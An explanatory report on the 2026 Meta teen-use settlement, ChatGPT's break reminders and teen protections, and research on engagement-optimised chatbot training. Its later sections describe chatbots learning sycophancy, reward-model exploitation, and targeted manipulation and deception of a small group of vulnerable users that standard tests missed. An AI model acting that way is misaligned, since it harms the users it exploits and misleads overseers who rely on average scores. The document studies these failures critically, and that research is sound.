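Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial was about whether Meta had misrepresented its features as not addictive. It was not about the content on Meta's platforms, for which a federal law, Section 230, protects companies. Mosseri's 90% figure was relevant to that question because, although it was accurate, a parent could easily conclude from it that most teenagers used the reminder. No court has decided whether the statement was deceptive, because Meta settled the day after Mosseri testified.

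### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Two other juries had already reached verdicts in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million.

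The Los Angeles verdict bears more directly on user-side tools. According to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026), the jury found that the companies were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) and autoplay (which starts the next video automatically). It also found that they had failed to warn users about the risks. A break reminder briefly interrupts the feed but leaves both features unchanged.

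In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as holding the companies liable for harm to a young woman's health. Both companies have appealed. In April the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled that Section 230 does not block the state's claims about Meta's design, removing one of the company's main defences there.

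After a New Mexico jury penalized Meta, a judge ordered the company in August to pay $567 million and change its apps. According to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), the judge said that Meta had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people, and Meta said it would appeal. PPC Land reports that the order caps accounts held by under-18s at 90 hours a month. This averages three hours a day, but a monthly cap doesn't prevent someone from spending eight hours on the apps in a single day.

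### The settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment the same day. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and under its terms the agreement sets no standard of care. The settlement therefore shows what Meta was willing to accept to end the case, but doesn't establish what the law would have required.

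Its central term is a daily limit of two hours for users under 18, counted across Instagram and Facebook together. After that, the feeds stop until midnight. A teenager can choose a stricter limit, but only a supervising parent can loosen it or switch it off, for that day, a week, 30 days or until further notice. A separate block closes the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also describes it as one only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence most notifications at night and during school hours.

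The two-hour limit has sizeable gaps because it excludes messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more. A teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video, although Meta may not suggest it. The agreement applies a single allowance across all of a teenager's known accounts, so switching between them doesn't give extra time.

Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls these "mandatory pauses", while Meta (2026) calls them "prompts" that are "designed to encourage intentional use". The agreement, which is backed by a court order, requires Meta to show the interruptions and to make them longer or more prominent as use continues. Unless the final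 design makes teenagers wait, however, they are break reminders rather than pauses.

Even so, these reminders are better than Take a Break because two of them depend on total use for the day. A girl who opens Instagram for three minutes at a time would see those two on about her 20th and 30th visits and reach the two-hour limit on her 40th.

The agreement also addresses the missing denominators by requiring Meta to give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. Another clause forbids misleading statements about how well Meta's safety features for teenagers work. It can be enforced only with 30 days' notice and the consent of a majority of a six-member committee of attorneys general, and the auditor has no part in the process.

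The compulsory limits don't apply to adults. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* that adults can adopt versions of some controls, such as daily reminders, but can't opt into Meta's full teenage settings.

### Terms that depend on rivals

Several terms become stricter if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube take on equivalent obligations, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an independent audit.

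| Term | At the start | If the rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |
| Payments to the states | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion |

The extra money also depends on the most profitable rivals making comparable payments. Meta's announcement names only TikTok and YouTube as the rivals that must join, but PPC Land found that the agreement also requires Snap to join. The announcement's total of about $18 billion includes Texas, which settled separately for $1 billion, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026).

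Meta defends this arrangement by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is plausible, and it also suits Meta, which doesn't want to be the only company turning teenagers away. Keller describes the contingent payment as a bounty that a corporation pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it.

TikTok has also already settled with Alabama. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes. Keller judges TikTok's commitments considerably weaker than Meta's, although these terms look almost identical. Alabama will receive a further $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok, so it too now has a financial interest in what they agree to.

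The Meta agreement's test for whether a new platform counts as a rival excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot. Even if every company on the list adopted the limits, a teenager who had reached all of them could still spend the rest of the evening talking to a chatbot.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the settlement leaves too much of the product unchanged. Jennifer King of Stanford University notes in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that it doesn't address infinite scroll, one of the features the Los Angeles jury blamed. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects that it relies too heavily on parents and doesn't confront the algorithms that keep children on the apps. Similarly, Béjar told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that a limit of two hours of cigarettes a day would leave the cigarettes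 as bad as before.

The terms on feeds and autoplay support these critics. Teenagers can choose a feed without personal recommendations and turn off autoplay, but both remain opt-in unless a parent requires them. The history of Take a Break suggests that few will use them. The feed option may get somewhat more use, because Meta must offer it prominently to each new teenage user and then every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off.

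The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the settlement goes too far. Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, argues that Meta will have to estimate every user's age, adults included, to find out whom to restrict. Teenagers can have the restrictions loosened only through a parent, who then learns a great deal about their online lives. Under the agreement, this includes the usernames of a teenager's contacts and of the people who message them. That is a serious drawback for a teenager with good reason to keep something from a parent. A firm limit for one age group requires some way of telling who belongs to it, so better drafting won't remove the privacy problem.

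### Early evidence on the limits

As of early December 2026, there is no compliance record. Meta has until late December to introduce the pauses and until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit and the night block. The auditor must publish a summary of each annual report, but the first is not due until well after February.

In a November 2026 letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues estimated what effect the rules would have had in the past by applying them to records of app use from a large American study of adolescents. Spangler (2026) reports the results in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*. The two-hour limit would have taken effect for only 7.7% of the teenagers if it covered Meta's apps alone, but for 63.1% if it covered all five major platforms together. On days of heavy use, it would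 have prevented 58 minutes of use on Meta's apps, or 120 minutes across the five platforms.

The gap is so wide because Instagram and Facebook made up only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on the five platforms. A teenager can easily spend four hours a day on social media but less than two hours on those two apps.

The night block would have affected many more people, though for less time. It would have applied at some point to 77.8% of those who used Meta's apps, but on the nights it applied it would have removed only ten minutes of use, compared with 37 minutes if all five platforms had closed. Ten minutes less use late at night may still be worthwhile. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician who has analysed the same adolescent study, told Michigan Public's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) that the block could make a big difference to teenagers' mental health.

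Hale describes the estimates as an outer limit, because they assume that the rules work perfectly and that a teenager locked out of Instagram doesn't open Snapchat. It will be hard to learn from the audits whether teenagers switch apps, because the auditor will have only Meta's records. Instagram use could fall by an hour a day in those records while the same teenagers spent that hour on TikTok. The estimates also can't be compared directly with TikTok's 1.5 minutes, because that figure was a measured average over ordinary days and the 58 minutes is a projection for days of heavy use.

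## What AI companies tell users about healthy use

OpenAI added a break reminder to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, about four years after Instagram introduced Take a Break. During a long session, a small window appears with the words "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

Neither label mentions stopping, though OpenAI could easily have added a button marked "Stop for tonight". *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the OpenAI post that announced the reminder, doesn't explain what the buttons do. The first presumably returns the user to the conversation. The second could be a polite way to leave or a rating of the reminder, and the label doesn't make clear which.

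### "In control of your time"

OpenAI describes the reminder as a way of keeping users in control of their time. The users who need it most are those who have lost that control, but it only asks them a question they can answer with a tap. OpenAI also promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", a goal they could easily meet without persuading anyone to stop.

In the same post, OpenAI writes that it isn't trying to hold people's attention, that it cares less about time spent and clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. TikTok's project manager, by contrast, had written privately that the company's time-limit tool was not meant to reduce time spent.

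The post's next claim is harder to reconcile with this, because it treats retention, which is also an engagement metric, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Suppose someone talks to ChatGPT every night until two. OpenAI has said that long sessions are not a success in themselves, but this person's daily return still counts as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Retention would look the same whether they found ChatGPT useful or couldn't keep away from it.

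OpenAI argues that its interests match the user's, because people who get real help will want to subscribe for years. That is a fair argument for a flat monthly fee, since subscribers pay the same however much they use the product. It is weaker for free accounts with advertising, where more use can mean more adverts. OpenAI promises on its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* not to show adverts to users it has identified as likely to be under 18, which removes the advertising incentive to encourage more use by the teenagers it identifies.

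OpenAI has made a related commitment about how it trains its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, states an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Three hours of conversation might help a lonely person or harm them, and the commitment is hard to check from outside unless OpenAI explains how it tells the two apart.

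The August post addressed faults in OpenAI's models as well as users' self-control. OpenAI admitted that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, a fault known as *sycophancy*, and that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also promised to change ChatGPT's answers so that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT helps them think the question through and leaves the decision to them.

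In a single post, OpenAI took responsibility for what ChatGPT tells people and left users to manage how long they use it. Most of what the company has done since divides responsibility the same way.

### Changing the answers

OpenAI's next step required nothing from users. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen.

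OpenAI made a larger change in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. The retraining partly aimed to reduce what the company calls emotional reliance, in which someone shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to *emotional overreliance*, meaning reliance on a chatbot that has become compulsive, displaces other relationships or reduces the user's autonomy. An *attachment* is an emotional bond with the chatbot and need not be harmful.

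The method is fairly simple in outline. OpenAI writes a detailed guide to good and bad responses, trains the model towards the good ones, and then measures how often its answers still fall short. OpenAI published three results for emotional reliance:

- In live traffic, it estimated that the share of answers falling short of the guide had dropped by about 80%.
- In difficult conversations that clinicians graded, the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o.
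- In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 97% of its answers complied with the guide, up from 50% for the previous version of GPT-5.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. By September 2026 it claimed more than a billion weekly users, and the same share of a billion would be 1.5 million people.

These are large improvements, and users didn't have to do anything to get them. But OpenAI wrote the guide, trained the model to follow it and designed the automated test. The clinicians who graded answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% is better evidence that the model follows OpenAI's guide than that the guide is right. The figures also measure only the model's answers, so they can't show whether people who were attached to ChatGPT slept more or saw their friends more often. A gambling company leaves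 a similar gap when it counts deposit limits but doesn't track its customers' losses.

In OpenAI's own example of a good answer, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to it more than to real people. ChatGPT kindly replies that it is there to add to what people give the user and can't replace them, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question is sensible, and a therapist might well ask it, but it also gives the user a reason to send another message.

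Improvements of this kind can also be partly lost when the company replaces the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports safety tests for the models that ChatGPT began using in August 2026. In long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers, 98.9% of the June model's messages complied with the emotional-reliance policy, compared with 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. Violations rose from about one message in 90 to one in 26. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this measure and says it saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the new model on real users. Because the test cases are deliberately difficult, these rates don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

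The same document has the first separate scores for users under 18. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 and its predecessor 0.937, again no clear difference. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that a voice model's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which the company describes as a slight regression.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that don't flatter it. Meta didn't disclose how many people used Take a Break until the figure came out in a trial. But while the August document lists encouraging teenagers to take breaks among the safeguards, its scores cover only the model's answers, not how many teenagers stop.

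### What parents can switch on

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* calls the settings "optional and flexible". To use them, a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. Either can undo the link at any time, though the parent gets a notice if the teenager does.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the default for every setting. Voice conversations, image generation, the use of a teenager's chats to improve the models, and a filter for sensitive content are all on by default. Quiet Hours, which blocks ChatGPT at times the parent chooses, and Study Hours, which opens new chats in a tutoring mode at scheduled times, are off by default.

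If a parent links the accounts and changes nothing, ChatGPT stays almost unrestricted apart from the content filter, and the teenager can use it at any hour. A parent can block ChatGPT from ten at night until seven in the morning, but can't set a daily limit of two hours for the teenager to use at any time, as the Meta settlement does.

The Youth AI Safety Institute is a testing group run by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. OpenAI could test that claim by publishing what share of teenage accounts are linked to a parent and what share have Quiet Hours switched on.

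Linking does turn on one safeguard by default. If OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, the parent can receive an alert that doesn't include the conversation. Adults can use a similar option, Trusted Contact, to name someone OpenAI can notify about a serious risk of suicide, but they have to set it up in advance.

### A default for teenagers

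Controls that depend on linked accounts do nothing for a teenager whose parents never link one. In 2026 OpenAI began to address this by predicting which users are under 18. The system uses signals such as the topics someone discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. An adult it wrongly classifies as a teenager can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI never receives the document.

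The Electronic Frontier Foundation's privacy objection to the Meta settlement also applies to OpenAI's age checks. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it, so an adult who doesn't want their age predicted may have to show their face to a third party instead.

In August 2026 OpenAI built a fuller version of the product on top of this system. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18. The model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also promised break reminders that "encourage teens to step away". On its help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, as of early December 2026, OpenAI says more cautiously that the reminders "may encourage breaks".

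OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes the reminders as helping to keep time spent with ChatGPT "intentional and balanced". Meta later described its own prompts in a similar way.

### Common Sense Media's tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it, mostly on accounts registered to teenagers. In October 2026, the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe for them. The results in the institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, are more mixed than the rating suggests. For example, ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play, and it generally didn't facilitate self-harm or disordered eating.

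ChatGPT's break reminders rarely appeared. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the testers saw two, both in conversations of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The institute infers that ChatGPT measures the length of a single chat, not total time. If so, it has the same limitation as Take a Break. A teenager who keeps one conversation going all evening would probably see a few reminders, so the tests may understate how often they appear for users who treat ChatGPT as a companion.

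Another reminder appeared much more often. When a teenager asks ChatGPT to do an assignment, it can suggest the tutoring mode instead. With tutoring switched off, ChatGPT made this suggestion in 91% of the test runs but still completed the assignment in all 80 runs. Before the launch, without the reminder, it had completed the assignment about 80% of the time.

The tests are also relevant to the promise about emotional dependence. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up on the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch, and found most of the answers functionally identical. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the friends' concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also agreed to talk all night, while noting that sleep is important. ChatGPT reliably suggested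 a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

Some of the answers had changed, though not always for the better. For mental health prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a referral, 28% of the earlier responses ended with a question, compared with 2% of the later ones. Many of the lost questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment. The later responses still included offers to keep helping, which might prolong conversations.

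The share of these responses that pointed to any professional resource fell from 77% to 74%, and the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that suggested a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. These shifts may have little to do with the teenage product, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main models on 6 August, during the first round of tests. The institute acknowledges that its tests can't separate the effect of the new settings from that of any change in the model.

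### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejects much of the assessment. In an Associated Press story, Ortutay's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company says that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. This objection applies to the most alarming result, in which testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without setting off an alert. OpenAI says that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it added this information to its help page after seeing a draft of the assessment.

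The institute says some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, but it doesn't say how many were in each group, so its evidence about established accounts is weaker than it first appears. Older test accounts did produce four alerts over several weeks. Still, a parent who links the accounts because they are worried tonight would want to know about a three-hour gap.

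*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) also reports OpenAI's answers on age detection and crisis referrals. The testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and told ChatGPT repeatedly over seven days that they were 13, but were never moved to the teenage version. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and the process can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too early. In the meantime, it adds some weaker protections. On crisis referrals, OpenAI says more hotlines appeared for under-18s in its own, larger data from the same period.

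OpenAI and Common Sense Media agree that a teenager can leave the tutoring mode in Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from a message, even during hours that a parent has set. OpenAI says it intended this flexibility after consulting teenagers and education experts, while Common Sense Media treats it as a failure. OpenAI's choice is defensible for homework, since a 17-year-old sometimes just needs an answer, but many parents would expect a schedule they had set to stay in force.

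None of these replies deals with the break reminders. Ortutay also notes that Common Sense Media takes funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. If that funding has any effect, it should make the evaluations more lenient.

Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that parents should have serious conversations with their children about AI and find them other sources of support. This is reasonable advice for parents who can't wait for a better product. It also shows how easily the work of protecting children falls back on families, even when the adviser blames the company.

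### Rivals and a bankrupt companion app

Other companies' chatbots have also done badly in such tests. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, assessed ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, and found that all four consistently failed to recognise and respond properly to mental health conditions that affect young people. The assessment tested the chatbots' answers, so it can't be used to rank the companies' advice on healthy use.

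Companies can usually withdraw their promises about wellbeing. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the child safety features at Google and OpenAI as largely voluntary. It also says that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to improve retention. A break reminder wouldn't help much if the chatbot messages the user again the next morning.

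Character.AI makes a *companion chatbot*, one designed or used for an ongoing social or romantic relationship. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the Character.AI Team said that the service was still running and that the company hoped to find a buyer by early December, but would close the platform if it received no workable bid. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the technology at $20 million. A buyer could acquire the technology without adopting the rules Character.AI had set for itself, unless a court or a law required it to.

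The group adds that teenagers may simply move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, much as Meta argued about rival social media apps.

### ChatGPT's measures on the ladder

OpenAI has publicly described its measures in unusual detail, and the institute credits it with disclosing more about the teenage launch than many companies do. The table shows where OpenAI's main measures fall on the ladder of measures.

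| Measure | Who must act | On by default? | Can the user dismiss or avoid it? | Results in OpenAI's announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder (message) | The user, every time | Yes | Yes, with a tap | None |
| Homework reminder (message) | The teenager, every time | Yes, for teenagers | Yes | None |
| Quiet Hours (opt-in tool) | A parent or the teenager, in advance | No | A teenager can unlink the accounts or change the device's time zone | None |
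| Study Hours (opt-in tool) | A parent or the teenager, in advance | No | Yes, by deleting a prefix | None |
| Safety alerts (default after linking) | The parent and teenager, by linking | Only once linked | A teenager can unlink the accounts | None |
| ChatGPT for Teens (default) | OpenAI | Yes, for users it identifies | Adults can verify their age; a teenager can register as an adult and may go undetected | Scores for the model's answers |
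| No romantic role-play for teenagers (ban on a feature) | OpenAI | Yes | The teenager has no setting for it | Scores for the model's answers |
| Sending distress conversations to another model (product change) | OpenAI | Yes | No, whichever model the user chose | No separate figure |
| Changed answers on emotional reliance (product change) | OpenAI | Yes | There is no setting for it | Yes, including declines |

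ChatGPT's tools for limiting time resemble those used in gambling and social media. Its break reminder requires as little of the user as the gambling slogan "take time to think" did, and OpenAI announced it without evidence that it reduces use. The only tool that closes the app is off until somebody sets a schedule, just as Instagram's Take a Break was off until a teenager found it. The institute found no published data on individual features that would let outsiders check OpenAI's claims about its launch for teenagers. Parents therefore have little way to verify those claims, much like parents who were told that more than 90% of teenagers kept Instagram's reminder on.

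OpenAI's changes to the model's answers go well beyond individual-responsibility framing. When OpenAI trains the model to stop presenting itself as a substitute for friends, it changes the product for everyone, including people who dismiss every pop-up window. British bookmakers put a slogan beside the roulette wheel but didn't change the wheel until the regulator slowed it down. OpenAI made its changes voluntarily and published test scores for some of them. They still aren't a product-level obligation, because OpenAI could reverse most of them in the next update.

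The measures also depend on age. OpenAI automatically applies stricter protections to teenagers under 18. Once it identifies a user as 18, it turns those protections off, ends the link with the parent and gives the user full control of the settings, even if the user still talks to ChatGPT late into the night.

OpenAI could also use ChatGPT's answers to limit how long users talk to it. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can respond to a user's mention of an exam at eight the next morning by bringing the conversation to a close. When the institute's testers asked whether they could talk all night, ChatGPT could have replied that it was late and declined to continue until morning. That would be heavy-handed as a general rule for adults, but for a 13-year-old it would be a modest change to an answer that OpenAI already controls.

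## How training and product targets can reward reliance

When a 13-year-old asks a chatbot whether they can talk all night, the reply comes from a model that the company trained and chose over other versions, often using data on how earlier users reacted. *Engagement optimisation* means choosing model behaviour or product features because they raise engagement metrics. A company can do this without planning to make people dependent, and even while its staff think they are only making the chatbot more helpful.

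Users rate a reply, answer it or come back the next day, and the company turns those reactions into a score. It uses the score to decide how the chatbot should behave, then repeats the process with users' reactions to the new behaviour.

The company can use the score in training or in a live comparison. In training, a second program, called a reward model, uses past reactions to predict how users would respond to a reply. The chatbot produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and the company adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. In a live comparison, or A/B test, the company gives each of two or more finished versions to a random group of users and launches the one with the best results.

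Unlike training, which can produce behaviour that nobody at the company proposed, a live test can only pick from the versions on offer. But if the company tests every update this way and builds each one on the last winner, the chatbot will still drift towards whatever the test measures. So removing user ratings from training doesn't solve the problem if the live test rewards the same behaviour.

### A worked example

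Suppose a company scores each style of reply with the formula S = q + λr, where q is the share of replies that users rate as good, r is next-day retention, and λ (lambda) is the weight the company gives to retention. Using invented numbers, a style that ends when the task is done has q = 0.80 and r = 0.40, while a style that invites more talk has q = 0.78 and r = 0.46.

| Weight on retention (λ) | Score of the style that ends | Score of the style that invites more talk |
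|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1/3 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

The second style loses 0.02 on ratings and gains 0.06λ on retention, so it scores higher overall when λ is more than one third. The company then launches it even though users like its replies slightly less.

The company in this example chose a λ of 0.5 because people do tend to come back to useful products, not because it wanted to create dependence. Six more of every 100 users now return the next day. Perhaps four of them had another question and two were up at midnight and couldn't leave the conversation alone, but the formula counts all six the same way. To tell them apart, the company would have to find out how many people stayed longer than they meant to and add a penalty for that to the formula.

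### Training chatbots to keep people talking

An early study openly selected chatbot replies for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on past conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Without any change to the chatbot itself, it then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one.

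In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. The team also followed new users of chatbots with three different reward models for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
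| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If ten users in 100 would otherwise have stayed, a 30% increase means 13.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace brought back about twice as many extra users as that model did, while barely lengthening their chats. Some retention therefore probably does reflect quality, as OpenAI maintains. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that, among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, the 10% with the longest sessions started fewer sessions, although this is only a correlation.

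The Chai study used a small model that is now very old, and its write-up still has an "X" where some of the figures should be. It also measured only use, so it can't show whether the people who stayed were better or worse off.

Meta has since described a much larger effort in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which a user chats, and depth is the amount of use among people who chat at all.

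Meta paid annotators to rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. To a lesser extent, it also used real users' behaviour to help select training examples. One signal was whether the user was likely to continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta then compared each new version with the current one for seven days, usually giving each to 10% of users.

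Engagement rose with seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model had rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on user conversations. Training had evidently exploited errors in the reward model. The team now treats any figure above 65% as a warning. This helps Meta avoid versions that people use less, but wouldn't necessarily catch one that leads to compulsive use.

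Much of the extra use may have been harmless. Over the same period, the characters' violations of their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people naturally talk more to a character that stays in role. Meta also screened each version for safety. But Nie and colleagues treat the gains in breadth and depth as the main signs of success, and a week of usage data can't show whether people talked more because they enjoyed it or because they felt compelled to.

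### Training on hearts

Another Meta team tested something close to the worked example on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's general assistant with three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The third reward, the predicted chance that a user would give the reply a heart emoji, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

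The team chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They used hearts as a substitute for retention, which they warn is much harder to predict from a single reply.

In a live test, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the strongest version received 28% more. Users give hearts to about one message in 1,000, so a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the strongest.

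The training also made the chatbot say goodbye too often. It answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing them a wonderful day. People tend to give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the reward favoured farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

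Training on user feedback can therefore shorten or lengthen conversations, depending on the signal. A company that wanted its chatbot to end conversations at midnight could presumably train it to do so. Han and colleagues understandably treated the goodbyes as a fault, since many came at the wrong moment. They name retention and engagement among the signals they hope to optimise next.

### Behaviour aimed at a few users

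An average score can also improve because the chatbot treats a few people badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained model on approval from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the users told a therapy-style chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

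The team then made only some of the users easy to exploit in this way. Even when they were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

If 20 of 1,000 users approve of being encouraged, a model that can tell them apart from the other 980 can raise its total score by encouraging only those 20, without lowering the others' ratings. A company that looks only at average ratings would see an improvement.

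Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on such tests but hardly changed the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a booking scenario, though, the chatbot trained on filtered data stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and began talking users out of the trip.

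No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They assumed the 2% figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many real users are exploitable. The experiment was also more about bad advice than dependence. Still, it shows that a feedback score can reward harm to a small group without anyone intending it, and that the usual checks may miss it.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for users' wellbeing, argues that the milder problem of sycophancy is predictable. If raters reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing.

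### The GPT-4o update

This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, on a much larger scale than in experiments. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its default model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

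Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

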